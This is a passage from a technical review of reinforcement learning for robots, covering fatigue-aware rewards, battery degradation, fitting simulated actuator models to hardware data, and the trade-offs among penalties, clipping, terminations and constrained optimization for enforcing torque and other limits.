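Limiting peak loads can prevent overload, but it doesn't measure how much of a part's life each motion uses. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) added that calculation to the reward. They trained a robot arm to push a 2 kg object and open a door with 3D-printed tools, aiming to extend the life of the tools rather than the arm's own gears or bearings.

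After each simulated attempt, their program:

1. Calculates the stress throughout the tool with finite element analysis, which divides the tool into many small pieces.
2. Counts the stress cycles in each piece with rainflow counting.
3. Adds up the damage D with Basquin's law and Miner's rule.
4. Finds the most damaged piece and estimates the remaining life as 1/D − 1, the number of further attempts the tool could survive.

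The policy earns a bonus for leaving the tool with a long remaining life only if it completes the task. Otherwise it could collect the bonus by failing without stressing the tool. Because the program calculates damage only after the attempt ends, it divides the bonus among the decisions made during the attempt, giving more to later ones. It scales the bonus according to recent attempts because nobody knows in advance what lifespan is achievable.

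In simulation, four differently shaped tools lasted between 1.33 and 8.01 times as long under the pushing policies as they did under policies trained only to do the task. Policies trained to minimize torque at the end of the arm did worse overall. They did poorly on one tool because the low-torque contact points put the greatest stress on a weak part. Low torque therefore did not reliably indicate low damage, even when a policy minimized it directly.

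Wu and colleagues then cut notches into two of the tools to make them fail sooner, and used them on a real arm until the tools broke. The table gives the average number of successful attempts across three trials. "Over" means they stopped the test before the tool failed.

| Task | Task reward only | With lifespan reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
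| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The lifespan reward helped in every case, and the tools broke near where the simulation predicted the shortest life. The size of the improvement was harder to predict. For opening the door with tool 2, the simulation predicted a 6.49-fold improvement, but the real tool lasted only 1.57 times as long. The notches may explain some of the difference, since they change the stress in the tool.

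Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) used a related method for wind farms in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained turbine controllers to produce more power without increasing fatigue loads by more than 10, 20 or 30% over a baseline. They express fatigue as a damage-equivalent load, the constant-size load cycle that would do as much damage as the actual varying loads. For the bearing in the earlier example, a steady load 19% above normal would do the same damage as doubling the load in one revolution out of ten. The controllers learned to avoid high fatigue loads, but those loads were estimates from a data-driven model.

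Some robot papers use "fatigue" differently. *SATA* (2025) gives each joint of a legged robot a fatigue state that reflects prolonged load and resembles muscle fatigue more than accumulated damage in metal. It penalizes torque in fatigued joints, which favors spreading the load across the legs.

A policy can also learn to cope with existing damage. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, October 2026) trained policies with randomly weakened joints. A second network estimates how much strength each joint has left, and the policy shifts work to the healthy ones. In tests with simulated degradation, it outperformed policies without these estimates on the main measures. The method doesn't try to prevent damage, and weakening a joint's commands doesn't reproduce other effects of wear, such as growing backlash.

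### Battery aging

Batteries lose capacity both with use (cycle aging) and while idle (calendar aging). Deep discharges generally do more damage than shallow ones.

*Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a controller for batteries that help stabilize a power grid. The reward includes an estimate of cycle aging, and the controller learned to avoid deep cycles. In numerical tests with real and synthetic grid signals, it reduced the calculated degradation compared with other controllers. The model leaves out calendar aging and temperature, so the controller could in principle reduce cycle aging by keeping a battery in a state that ages it faster at rest.

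*Constrained Optimal Planning to Minimize Battery Degradation of Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of battery aging. The method plans the robot's route by conventional optimization, without a learned policy, and was tested in a case study.

### Why nobody has tested a whole lifetime

None of these studies ran a robot's gears, bearings or batteries to the end of their normal life to check whether the new controller made them last longer. Wu and colleagues came closest, but they tested notched plastic tools.

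Such tests are slow and expensive because parts last a long time and identical parts fail at different times, so each policy has to be tested on several. If a gearbox lasts about 2,000 hours, comparing two policies with ten gearboxes each takes about 40,000 hours of operation. Ten robots running day and night would need more than five months, and the team would probably have changed the policy by then. The tests also destroy every gearbox, and a failure during a run can make the robot fall and damage other parts.

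Higher loads make a test faster, but the result then depends on b, the exponent of the stress-life curve. If b is 9, doubling the load shortens the test by a factor of 512. If the true value is 8, the factor is only 256, and an engineer who assumed 9 overestimates the part's normal life by a factor of two. Higher loads can also cause a different kind of failure, such as a tooth breaking in a gear that would normally have worn out.

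## Fitting actuator models to hardware data

A simulator can reproduce a motor's limits, friction and delays only after someone has measured them on a real machine. A test bench gives clean measurements, but a motor can behave differently once it is back in a leg with its own firmware and wiring. Many teams therefore work from recordings of the whole robot. They have four main ways to bring the simulated and real actuators into agreement:

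| Approach | What it needs from the robot | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit physical parameters | commands and joint angles | values for inertia, friction and delay | can't add an effect that the equation lacks |
| Train a network to predict torque | joint angles, speeds and measured torque | torque, calculated from recent joint motion | unreliable outside its data |
| Train a network to correct torque | torque commands and joint angles | torque to add to the simulator's own | unreliable outside its data |
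| Change the motor's controller | a few motor constants | a real joint that responds like the simulated one | can't exceed the real motor's limits |

### Fitting physical parameters

The first approach keeps the simulator's equation for each joint and adjusts the numbers in it. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, use this equation, apart from a term for corrections by the motor's firmware:

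I a + d v = sat(Kp (q_des − q + b) − Kd v) + τ_f

Here I is the joint's effective inertia, d its damping, τ_f its friction and b a constant error in its angle. The function sat clips the torque to a fixed limit. All joints share one delay, so a robot with n joints has 4n + 1 unknown parameters, or 49 for a typical four-legged robot with 12 joints.

Their method, PACE, estimates these numbers from 20 to 60 seconds of recorded joint angles. The researchers hang the robot up and swing all its joints at a steadily rising frequency. Then 4,096 simulated copies of the robot replay the same commands with different parameters. CMA-ES, the algorithm that Miller and colleagues used for Spot, searches for the values that minimize the squared error in joint angle. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

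The legs swing in the air because ground contact would add unmeasured forces. With a foot on the ground, the robot's body would also add 10 to 100 times the inertia of the leg and motor, hiding the actuator's own behavior.

The researchers have to know the PD gains in advance. Doubling the inertia, damping, friction and both gains would leave the joint's motion unchanged as long as its torque stayed within the limit, so joint angles alone can't distinguish the two cases.

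Fitted parameters don't always match the true physical values. On a single motor, the fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the rotor and within 15% with a weight attached. On the complete robot Tytan, one hip's fitted motor inertia was about four times what the motor alone should have. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute this partly to a design file that underestimated the leg's inertia, which the fit compensated for by raising the motor's. The simulated leg still moved like the real one, even with PD gains that the fit had not used.

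They also tested PACE on ANYmal, a 53 kg four-legged robot. With a policy trained on the uncorrected robot description, the robot lost its balance when commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, and a crane had to catch it. It walked at about 0.85 m/s with the policy trained using PACE.

With the model fitted using PACE, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s on hardware, because the battery capped its current at 32 A. The model's equation doesn't include the battery, so no choice of the 49 parameters could have reproduced the cap. The hardware did limit the robot's top speed, as Bjelonic and colleagues say, but they don't attribute the limit to the model, which predicted too high a speed because it left out the battery. They plan to add voltage and current limits to the fit.

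### Predicting torque from joint motion

Some actuators are too complicated to model with a short equation. An earlier version of ANYmal had a spring between each motor and joint, and one published model of this actuator had nearly 100 parameters. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used an actuator network instead of an equation. The network predicts each joint's torque from the joint's position error and speed now, 10 ms ago and 20 ms ago.

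Training it required measured torques, which ANYmal's joints could provide. The researchers moved the feet up and down by 5 to 10 cm at 1 to 25 Hz, let them hit the ground, and pushed the robot by hand. Less than four minutes of recording gave over a million samples from the 12 joints. Networks trained on a narrower range of frequencies made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally.

The table gives the typical error in predicted torque, first on recordings held back from training and then on recordings of the robot running its learned policies.

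| Actuator model | Held-back recordings | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal actuator | 3.55 N·m | 5.74 N·m |
| Actuator network | 0.74 N·m | 0.97 N·m |

The network's error grew by 31% on the policies' motions, which differed from its training motions. The ideal actuator's error grew by 62%, so the network remained more accurate.

On the robot, a policy trained with the network ran at 1.5 m/s, compared with 1.58 m/s in simulation, and used the joints' full torque and speed. With policies trained using an ideal actuator or a hand-tuned physical model, the robot fell before completing a step. Its limbs shook violently, which Hwangbo and colleagues suspect was due to inaccurate delays in the models, so missing limits on strength probably had little to do with the failure.

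An actuator network can learn a limit only if its inputs contain enough information to determine when the limit applies. This network uses 20 ms of data from a single joint, so it cannot predict a voltage drop caused by the other joints or a loss of torque after ten minutes of heating. Hwangbo and colleagues mention a similar problem with hydraulic actuators that share one pressure reservoir, and suggest modeling them all with a single larger network.

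Bjelonic and colleagues compared PACE with the manufacturer's current actuator network for ANYmal. PACE matched the legs' motion in the air more closely, while the network left an error of about 5° in one hip. Policies trained with either model walked forward about equally well, but PACE needed no torque measurements.

### Correcting the simulated torque

Most commercial robots have no torque sensors at their joints. Engineers can estimate torque from motor current, but the estimate is poor when the gearbox has a lot of friction. The arm that Fey and colleagues trained to throw balls uses harmonic drives. Their friction changes with speed and load, and their response lags behind the command.

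Their Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN) needs only torque commands and joint angles. If a simulated joint and a real one start in the same state, receive the same command and end up at different angles, some extra torque in the simulator would have closed the gap. The network learns to supply that torque:

minimize ‖f_real(s, τ) − f_sim(s, τ + δ(e))‖

Here f_real and f_sim give the next state of the real and simulated joints, s is the current state, and τ is the commanded torque. The correction δ depends on e, the joint's position and speed errors over the last 100 ms. The same network handles each of the arm's joints separately, so it cannot learn how the arm's links exert forces on one another.

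The correct value of δ at each moment is unknown, so the researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning. Each episode starts at a random point in the recordings and replays 20 seconds of torque commands. The network is rewarded for keeping the simulated joint angles close to the recorded ones, with a small extra reward for changing its correction smoothly. Because the replays are long, the network learns to avoid small errors that build up over time.

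The recordings contained no throws or other learned behavior:

- The researchers sent square and sine waves of torque to one joint at a time, at 12 combinations of size and frequency for each wave. This gave about 50 seconds of data per joint.
- They then sent random torques to all joints at once for about five minutes, with a new value every 5 to 400 ms.

Fey and colleagues did not rely on the network to learn the motors' limits. While training the throwing policies, they also clipped each motor's torque to a straight torque-speed line, with full torque still available for braking. A second limit covers the whole arm:

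|τ₁v₁| + |τ₂v₂| + … ≤ P_max

If five joints each use 60 watts, they exceed a total limit of 250 watts and their power must be reduced, even if every joint is within its own limit. The researchers added this rule after finding that it helped keep the real arm from triggering its manufacturer's power protection. Fey and colleagues show the arm triggering this protection when it tries to lift a dumbbell by strength alone. The learned policy instead lifted a 10-pound dumbbell by leaning the robot's body back to swing the weight up.

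### Six ways to prepare a robot for throwing

To compare UAN with other methods, the researchers fixed the arm to a stationary base and trained a throwing policy in each of six simulators.

| Simulator | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Default | strayed from the planned motion and failed to throw |
| Domain randomization of PD gains, friction and motor inertia | unstable, far from the simulated motion |
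| The same, with a policy that estimates the parameters as it moves | better, but still unstable |
| Fitted friction, damping and motor inertia | threw the ball, but jittered |
| Actuator network trained on motor current | threw less well than in simulation |
| UAN | longest throws and smallest gap from simulation |

UAN also matched a recorded throw most closely, although its training data contained no throws. The actuator network stayed reasonably accurate over that five-second throw but diverged from the real arm when it replayed the five-minute recordings.

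UAN was clearly the best of the six for an arm with harmonic drives and no torque sensors, but this doesn't show that correcting torque is always better than predicting it. The actuator network learned from motor current, which doesn't capture the gearbox's friction, so it might have done better with the torque sensors that Hwangbo and colleagues had. The fitted model used only three kinds of parameter and, unlike PACE, included no delay.

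The whole robot threw the ball about 20 m, slightly farther than in simulation. Fey and colleagues suspect that they modeled the contact between the ball and its bucket inaccurately, an error that UAN can't correct.

### Making the hardware match the simulator

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (July 2026) changes the controller inside each real joint rather than the simulator. In simulation, each joint has a constant inertia and an ideal PD controller. On the robot, a controller running at 500 Hz makes the real joint follow the motion this model predicts. Its feedforward part uses a simple motor model to calculate the torque needed, and its feedback part corrects the remaining error. An optional disturbance observer compares the commanded torque with the torque implied by the joint's measured motion and cancels the difference, which comes from effects such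 as friction.

The researchers measured how far a single servo and a seven-joint arm strayed from their simulated motions, averaging over five runs.

| Controller | Single joint | End of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 0.049 rad | 37 mm |
| Simple PD | 0.033 rad | 4.7 mm |
| Feedforward and feedback | 0.0026 rad | 2.6 mm |
| The same with disturbance observer | 0.0018 rad | 1.3 mm |

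They also tried ASAP, which uses recordings from the robot to learn a correction to the policy's commands. It did little better than the factory controller on the arm. But they had set up ASAP themselves, and its large corrections made training unstable, so the result may be due more to their setup than to the limits of learned corrections in general.

With this approach, engineers who replace a motor can retune its controller instead of retraining the policy. The controller can compensate for friction, but it clips its current to the motor's maximum, and beyond that point the real joint falls behind the simulated one. The simulated joint therefore still needs limits that the real motor can meet. The method also treats each joint's inertia as constant, which is reasonable with the paper's gear ratios of 99:1 and higher but not with the low ratios common in fast legged robots.

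### Why random parameters can't supply a missing term

Domain randomization draws a simulator's parameters at random. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to adding a torque τ_DR(s, p) to the rigid-body equation, where s is the robot's state and p is the set of random parameters. Different draws of p change the torque's size, but the simulator's equations fix its form, so randomization can cover a missing effect only if some draw of p produces the same torque as that effect.

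For example, the joint from the section on torque and speed can deliver 40 N·m at up to 24 radians per second but only 10 N·m at 36. A simulator with a constant torque limit might randomly vary motor strength between 80% and 120%, which gives the simulated joint between 32 and 48 N·m at 36 radians per second. Widening the range to include 25% strength would allow the correct 10 N·m at that speed, but the joint would then also have only 10 N·m at rest, because each sampled strength applies at every speed.

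Random damping comes closer to the real motor's behavior. A damping of 0.83 N·m·s/rad removes 30 N·m at 36 radians per second, which leaves the correct 10 N·m at full command. But it also removes 20 N·m at 24 radians per second, where the real motor still delivers the full 40 N·m.

Broad randomization works well when the equations contain the right term and only its size is uncertain. Hu and colleagues made Saturn Lite walk by adding static friction to the simulator and varying it. Ongan and colleagues varied how far the battery voltage dropped under load. In both cases, someone had to add the term to the simulator before it could be randomized. Randomization can also leave enough margin to tolerate a small effect that the simulator omits, especially in slow tasks.

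That margin lowers performance because a policy that has to work with weak motors can't use the full strength of strong ones unless its sensor readings distinguish the two. Fey and colleagues warn that excessive randomization can reduce peak performance for this reason.

Bjelonic and colleagues didn't randomize the robot's dynamics at all. They say their precise model let ANYmal walk with straighter knees. The robot's cost of transport was 1.27, compared with 1.86 in an earlier test. But the earlier test was run on a warmer day, with an older version of the robot and a different policy, so the effect of dropping randomization on the cost of transport is unknown.

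### Random torques without a fixed formula

Cha and colleagues replaced most of the random parameters with random torques. At the start of each training episode, the program creates a small neural network with random weights and never trains it. The network takes in the robot's current state and outputs extra torques of up to 50 N·m at each joint, plus a force of up to 80 N on the body. Half of the simulated robots train without these disturbances so that the policy can still learn a proper gait.

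The researchers trained policies for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, and tested them in a second simulator. In one test, they added a spring to every joint, an effect absent from all the training simulators. The table gives average speeds for a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s.

| Test | Random parameters | Random forces and motor strength | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
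| Maximum damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs at the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The policy trained with random networks handled the springs best, though it lost more than half its speed. The policy trained with random parameters was slow even with standard joints, so its failure with springs may be partly due to a poor policy rather than the limits of randomization.

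On the real robot, all three methods performed about equally well in ordinary conditions. The robot was also tested on a soft gym mat, which shows how policies handle unfamiliar ground more than unfamiliar motors. There, every policy trained with random parameters fell, some trained with random forces succeeded, and all trained with random networks succeeded.

Random networks can produce many more kinds of error than random parameters, but a policy trained with them can't learn which errors occur on real hardware. The network weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so in any given state the extra torque is as likely to help the joint as to hinder it. But back-EMF always reduces the torque available to speed up a joint. The extra torque also depends only on the current state, so it can't represent a motor that weakens after minutes of work. A policy trained this way may tolerate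 a moderate loss of torque, but it can still learn a gait that needs more torque than the motor can produce.

### What gentle recordings leave out

Engineers usually start with gentle motions because violent ones can break the robot. Even on a test bench, one of Bjelonic and colleagues' trials snapped a lever. But gentle motions reveal little about the actuator's limits. As in the earlier spin-up example, a constant-torque model can be almost right at low speed and badly wrong at high speed.

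Suspended robots often can't move fast enough to reveal the difference. Bjelonic and colleagues could swing the suspended ANYmal's legs at no more than 2 Hz. At that frequency, a joint that swings 0.3 radians to each side reaches a peak speed of 3.8 radians per second, less than half of ANYmal's maximum of 8.5. Slow effects also require long recordings. A twenty-second recording contains almost no information about heating, and Ségas and colleagues used hours of recordings to fit their thermal network.

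Outside the range of its training data, a network's prediction depends largely on how its units respond to large inputs, rather than on measurements. In Hwangbo and colleagues' network, the units' outputs level off, so the predicted torque approaches a constant as speed rises, whereas a real motor's torque falls to zero. In UAN, the units' outputs keep growing with large positive inputs, so the correction can keep growing too.

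An optimizer makes these errors more likely to matter because it keeps whatever scores best. Suppose 100 gaits would all reach 3 m/s on the real robot, and the fitted model is unbiased but has random errors of typically 0.1 m/s. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 3.25 m/s on average. With 10,000 gaits, it will be about 3.4 m/s. The overestimate comes from selecting the highest prediction.

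Adding a known physical limit to a learned actuator model reduces the risk that an optimizer will exploit the model's errors. Fey and colleagues' torque-speed limit applies at every speed, including those absent from the recordings, but it needs correct values for the motor's maximum torque and speed.

### Training, measuring and refitting

Since the first recordings can't cover everything a policy will do, engineers often repeat the whole process:

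1. Fit the actuator model to safe motions.
2. Train a policy in the fitted simulator.
3. Run it on the robot, raising the speed in small steps and recording joint motion, motor current, battery voltage and temperature.
4. Run the same commands in simulation and look for where the two robots diverge.
5. Refit the parameters, or add a missing term, and train again.

The choice in step 5 depends on the pattern of the errors. If they look similar at every speed and load, new parameter values may be enough. If they appear only at high speed, when several joints work together, or after ten minutes of operation, the model probably lacks a term. The diagnosis was easy for ANYmal because its recorded current stopped rising at 32 A.

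New data from the policy's own motions covers the states that the policy visits most, where exploitation is also most likely. Spot ran much faster after one round of fitting to such data and retraining. But the retrained policy may move into states that the previous one never visited, so engineers have to check the fit again.

The cycle corrects optimistic errors more reliably than pessimistic ones. If the model overestimates torque in some region, policies operate there and the next recordings reveal the error. Policies avoid regions where the model underestimates torque, so those errors can persist through every round. Engineers who want the robot's full performance therefore also have to record motions that the current policy would not choose.

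A fitted model also becomes less accurate over time as the actuator's parameters shift. Bjelonic and colleagues list temperature and aging among the causes, and suggest adjusting inertia and damping while the robot operates. Small changes may not matter much, since Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies for more than three months without retraining, even after they installed a new drive with a spring three times as stiff.

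## Penalizing limit violations or building the limits into the simulator

An engineer who has measured a limit still has to decide where in the training program to put it. Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 20 N·m and the policy commands 30. There are five common ways to handle this:

| Method | Torque in the simulator | What the policy experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 30 N·m | the benefit of the extra torque, minus a price |
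| Clipping inside the actuator | 20 N·m | the same motion as a command for 20 N·m |
| Ending the episode | 30 N·m | the extra torque now, but no later reward |
| Constraint with a multiplier | 30 N·m | a price that rises until the policy obeys the limit on average |
| Tracked state, such as temperature | 20 N·m, or less if the motor is hot | the same command produces less torque after hard work |

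In three of the five, the simulated joint delivers the 30 N·m, so the policy can learn that exceeding the limit is penalized but not that it is impossible.

### The price of exceeding a limit

Suppose each newton-metre of torque τ earns a reward of 2, so the policy maximizes 2τ. With a squared penalty of weight w, its objective above the limit is:

2τ − w(τ − 20)²

The reward minus the penalty peaks at τ = 20 + 1/w, where w is the penalty weight. A weight of 0.1 gives 30 N·m, a weight of 1 gives 21 N·m, and a weight of 100 gives 20.01 N·m. No finite weight gives exactly 20 N·m, because a squared penalty is flat at the limit, so a small enough excess adds less penalty than reward.

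A linear penalty has a slope right from the limit:

2τ − k(τ − 20)

If k is above 2, each newton-metre beyond the limit adds more penalty than reward, so the best torque is exactly 20 N·m, and the penalty is called exact. If k is below 2, the optimizer raises the torque past the limit until something else stops it.

Engineers often use a linear penalty for joint-angle violations. *MPC-Injection* (2026) and *Bridging the Gap* (2026) both penalize each joint in proportion to how far its angle goes past the limit, but use squared penalties for joint acceleration and changes in command.

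### Why an exact penalty is fragile

The penalty weight k has to exceed the reward gained per extra newton-metre in every situation, and that gain varies. Extra knee torque might add 2 to the reward per newton-metre during an ordinary step and 5 while the robot pushes off for a jump. With k = 3, the joint stays at its 20 N·m limit during the step. During the push-off, each extra newton-metre still brings a net gain of 2, so the policy uses all the torque the simulator allows.

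A squared penalty of weight 1 would give 21 N·m during the step and 22.5 N·m during the push-off. Both torques are slightly wrong, whereas the linear penalty gives exactly the right torque in one case and fails completely in the other.

Nobody knows the largest slope in advance, because the value of extra torque includes later rewards and changes as the policy improves. A very large k would cover most cases, but it causes a different error during training. Suppose the program adds exploration noise by drawing each torque from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 N·m. The best center for the curve is where the chance of exceeding the limit equals 2/k:

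| Linear penalty k | Best center of the torque curve |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20.9 N·m |
| 4 | 20.0 N·m |
| 20 | 17.4 N·m |
| 200 | 15.3 N·m |

A heavy penalty therefore makes the policy give up usable torque to keep its random commands below the limit.

Penalties also interfere with one another. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated legged robot to trot without letting its feet slip. With a slip penalty weight of 100, the feet slipped at 0.17 m/s on average. Raising the weight to 10,000 reduced the slip to 0.05 m/s but lowered the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78. They chose a weight of 1,000, which gave 0.09 m/s, but adding a penalty on the gait raised the slip to 0.12 m/s.

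Tuning the penalties took nine rounds of training, while setting constraints in physical units took three. This comparison is weak evidence because the researchers were demonstrating their own constraint method. The rebound in slipping is more informative because any new reward term can change the balance among the old ones.

### Letting the algorithm set the price

Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes reward while keeping the expected value of some cost below a limit. One approach uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that the program adjusts during training:

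2τ − λ(τ − 20)

The program raises λ while the average torque is above 20 N·m and lowers it while the average is below. In this example, λ moves toward the slope of the reward, which is 2, and the engineer doesn't need to know that slope.

The example also shows how training can become unstable. The best torque is the highest the simulator permits when λ is slightly below 2, and zero when λ is slightly above 2, so the policy can swing between these extremes as λ moves above and below 2. Most real tasks are less extreme, but Kim and colleagues describe multiplier methods as sensitive to their settings and often unstable.

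Limiting average torque is also a poor way to limit peak torque, because a joint that alternates between 0 and 40 N·m averages only 20. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the share of joints outside the allowed torque range and required its average over time to stay below 0.025. On a robot with 12 joints, that still allows one joint to exceed its limit almost 30% of the time.

They enforced the limit with a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. Applied to the torque example, the barrier gives this objective:

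2τ + (1/t) log(20 − τ)

With the barrier, the best torque is 20 − 1/(2t) N·m, which is slightly below the 20 N·m limit. It is 19.5 N·m for t = 1 and 19.95 N·m for t = 10. In the robot experiments, a small t produced wide safety margins and a lower task reward, while a large t left some constraints violated after training.

The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, and an untrained policy usually violates many limits. The program therefore starts each limit slightly above the policy's current cost and tightens it as the cost falls.

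Kim and colleagues used this method to train seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, with torque costs of at most 0.004. Raibo, a real four-legged robot with 12 joints, had a torque cost of 0.002 over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking. At least one of Raibo's joints was therefore over its torque limit for between 0.2% and 2.4% of the time, depending on how often violations at different joints coincided.

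The torque and speed limits came from the robots' description files, so each was a fixed maximum, independent of the other. Constrained optimization enforces only the limits an engineer specifies, so it doesn't correct fixed limits that should have been a torque-speed envelope, in which the maximum torque depends on speed.

### Ending the episode

A simple way to forbid a violation is to end the episode when it occurs, so that the policy loses all later reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) tried this in *CaT* on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints, but the policy learned nothing. They think this was because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, which cuts off the reward before the policy can learn from it.

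Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), makes the loss depend on the size of the violation:

δ = p_max · clip(c / c_max, 0, 1)

Here c is the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, c_max is a running average of the largest recent violations, and p_max is the highest termination probability. The program calculates δ for every constraint, takes the largest value, and multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the policy can also learn to recover from a violation.

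For most constraints, including torque, p_max rises from 5% to 25% during training, but for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces, it is 100%.

CaT resembles a linear penalty whose slope grows with the future reward. In the torque example, 20 N·m earns 40 per step, which totals 4,000 if the algorithm discounts later reward by 1% per step. With p_max at 25% and c_max at 10 N·m, exceeding the limit by 1 N·m for one step gives a δ of 2.5%. The robot then loses about 100 in future reward and gains 2, so the best torque is exactly 20 N·m. It would still be 20 N·m if the extra torque earned 5, and doubling every reward would also double the penalty.

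The table shows the results on flat ground in simulation, where the torque limit was 3 N·m. N-P3O is a constrained algorithm that applies a linear penalty until the policy satisfies the constraint.

| Method | Task reward | Time with any joint above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End all reward at any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| CaT with p_max at 100% for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
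| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues built the N-P3O version themselves. When Kim and colleagues tested a similar algorithm on Raibo, the torque cost rounded to zero. The 8% may therefore reflect the tight limit on Solo-12 or how Chane-Sane's team set up N-P3O, rather than a general weakness of linear penalties.

On the real Solo-12, a CaT policy crossed stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also expressed the walking task as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

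A third version enforced the constraints on walking style, such as keeping the body level, even on rough ground, where the other versions dropped them. Its success rate fell to 34% and its torque violations rose to 3.7%, because the style constraints conflicted with the tilting needed to climb a platform.

### Why some violations remain

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* why CaT usually leaves some violations. A small violation carries only a small probability of termination, so the best policy accepts it whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss. They describe constraints with p_max below 100% as strong preferences rather than guarantees.

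Because δ depends only on the largest violation, smaller violations at the same moment don't increase it. If a knee exceeds its torque limit by 50% of its recent maximum violation, a hip can exceed its own limit by 40% of its recent maximum violation without raising δ. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) treats this rule as an advantage because engineers can add constraints without retuning the others. It also points out that CaT checks every step, so a policy can't make up for a violation by staying within the limits at other times.

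Terminations can encourage the policy to violate a limit if the reward includes large penalties. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task but loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. A violation with a δ of 25% raises the total to −1.5, and one with a δ of 100% raises it to 0.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding low power instead of penalizing high power. Their reward is proportional to e^(−ψ/μ), where ψ is power and μ is a scaling constant. This reward is never negative, so losing part of it can only lower the score.

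Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work in lunar gravity. They set the torque limits below what the motors could briefly deliver, to extend the actuators' life and limit heating. The constrained policy spent as little as a tenth as much time violating limits of this kind as an unconstrained policy did, and it never violated limits with a p_max of 100%. The researchers did not test the policy on a real robot.

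### Can well-tuned penalties do as well?

A weak penalty or none is an easy baseline to beat. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, also compared constraints with stronger penalties. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk smoothly and measured how often at least one joint exceeded a limit on acceleration or on the rate of change of its command. Their method, DeCap, extends CaT by applying a small termination probability once a quantity reaches 70% of its limit, and it sets tighter limits for the arms than for the legs and waist.

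| Method | Acceleration, upper body | Acceleration, lower body | Command rate, upper body | Command rate, lower body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothness penalty | 7.90% | 5.10% | 6.20% | 6.80% |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.89% | 3.22% | 0.15% | 1.22% |
| CaT | 0.31% | 0.18% | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| Stronger smoothness penalties | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| DeCap | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

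The stronger penalties did better than CaT in three of the four columns and gave a slightly higher task reward. The upper-body columns are unfair to CaT, because Panchal and colleagues trained it with the looser lower-body limits for the whole robot. In the lower-body columns, the two methods are about equal. The comparison doesn't cover torque violations.

DeCap did best overall, but its results depend on its settings. A sharper version cut violations to between 0.02% and 0.05% but raised the error in walking speed from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s. When the early warning began at 50% of each limit instead of 70%, training collapsed, and upper-body acceleration violations rose to 3.5%.

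Panchal and colleagues also ran three of the policies on the real robot. The CaT policy and the one trained with stronger penalties moved the upper body about equally smoothly. The DeCap policy roughly halved upper-body acceleration.

Engineers can set constraints in newton-metres or radians per second, and the numbers keep their meaning on another robot. This advantage over penalties is more reliable than a reduction in violations, because carefully tuned penalties sometimes produce as few. When Kim and colleagues applied penalties tuned for Raibo to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, the robot followed its speed commands poorly. Their constraint method lost much less performance in the same transfer, after one reward weight was automatically adjusted for mass.

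### What the policy can't learn from clipping

Clipping inside the actuator prevents the simulated joint from ever exceeding the limit, but it also gives all commands beyond the limit the same effect. If a policy's random commands all fall above the limit, between 34 and 46 N·m, the results don't show whether less torque would work better.

The 2τ example shows how a policy can get there. When commands are centered on 20 N·m with noise of 2 N·m, half of them fall below the limit, and the joint delivers 19.2 N·m on average. Raising the center to 24 N·m increases the average delivered torque to 19.98 N·m. Training therefore keeps pushing the command upward, though more and more weakly, and no equally strong signal brings it back down.

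A small penalty on the command before clipping provides that signal, but a penalty on the clipped torque doesn't. For KAIST Hound, the penalty on abrupt changes in the command provided it.

### Torque limits that block learning

A correct limit can still prevent a policy from learning. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) summarizes experiments that Farzad Abdolhosseini published in 2019. He trained simulated characters with PPO after multiplying their default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Higher limits gave higher rewards. With lower limits, training was more likely to get stuck with a poor way of moving, and below a certain factor the characters didn't learn to walk at all.

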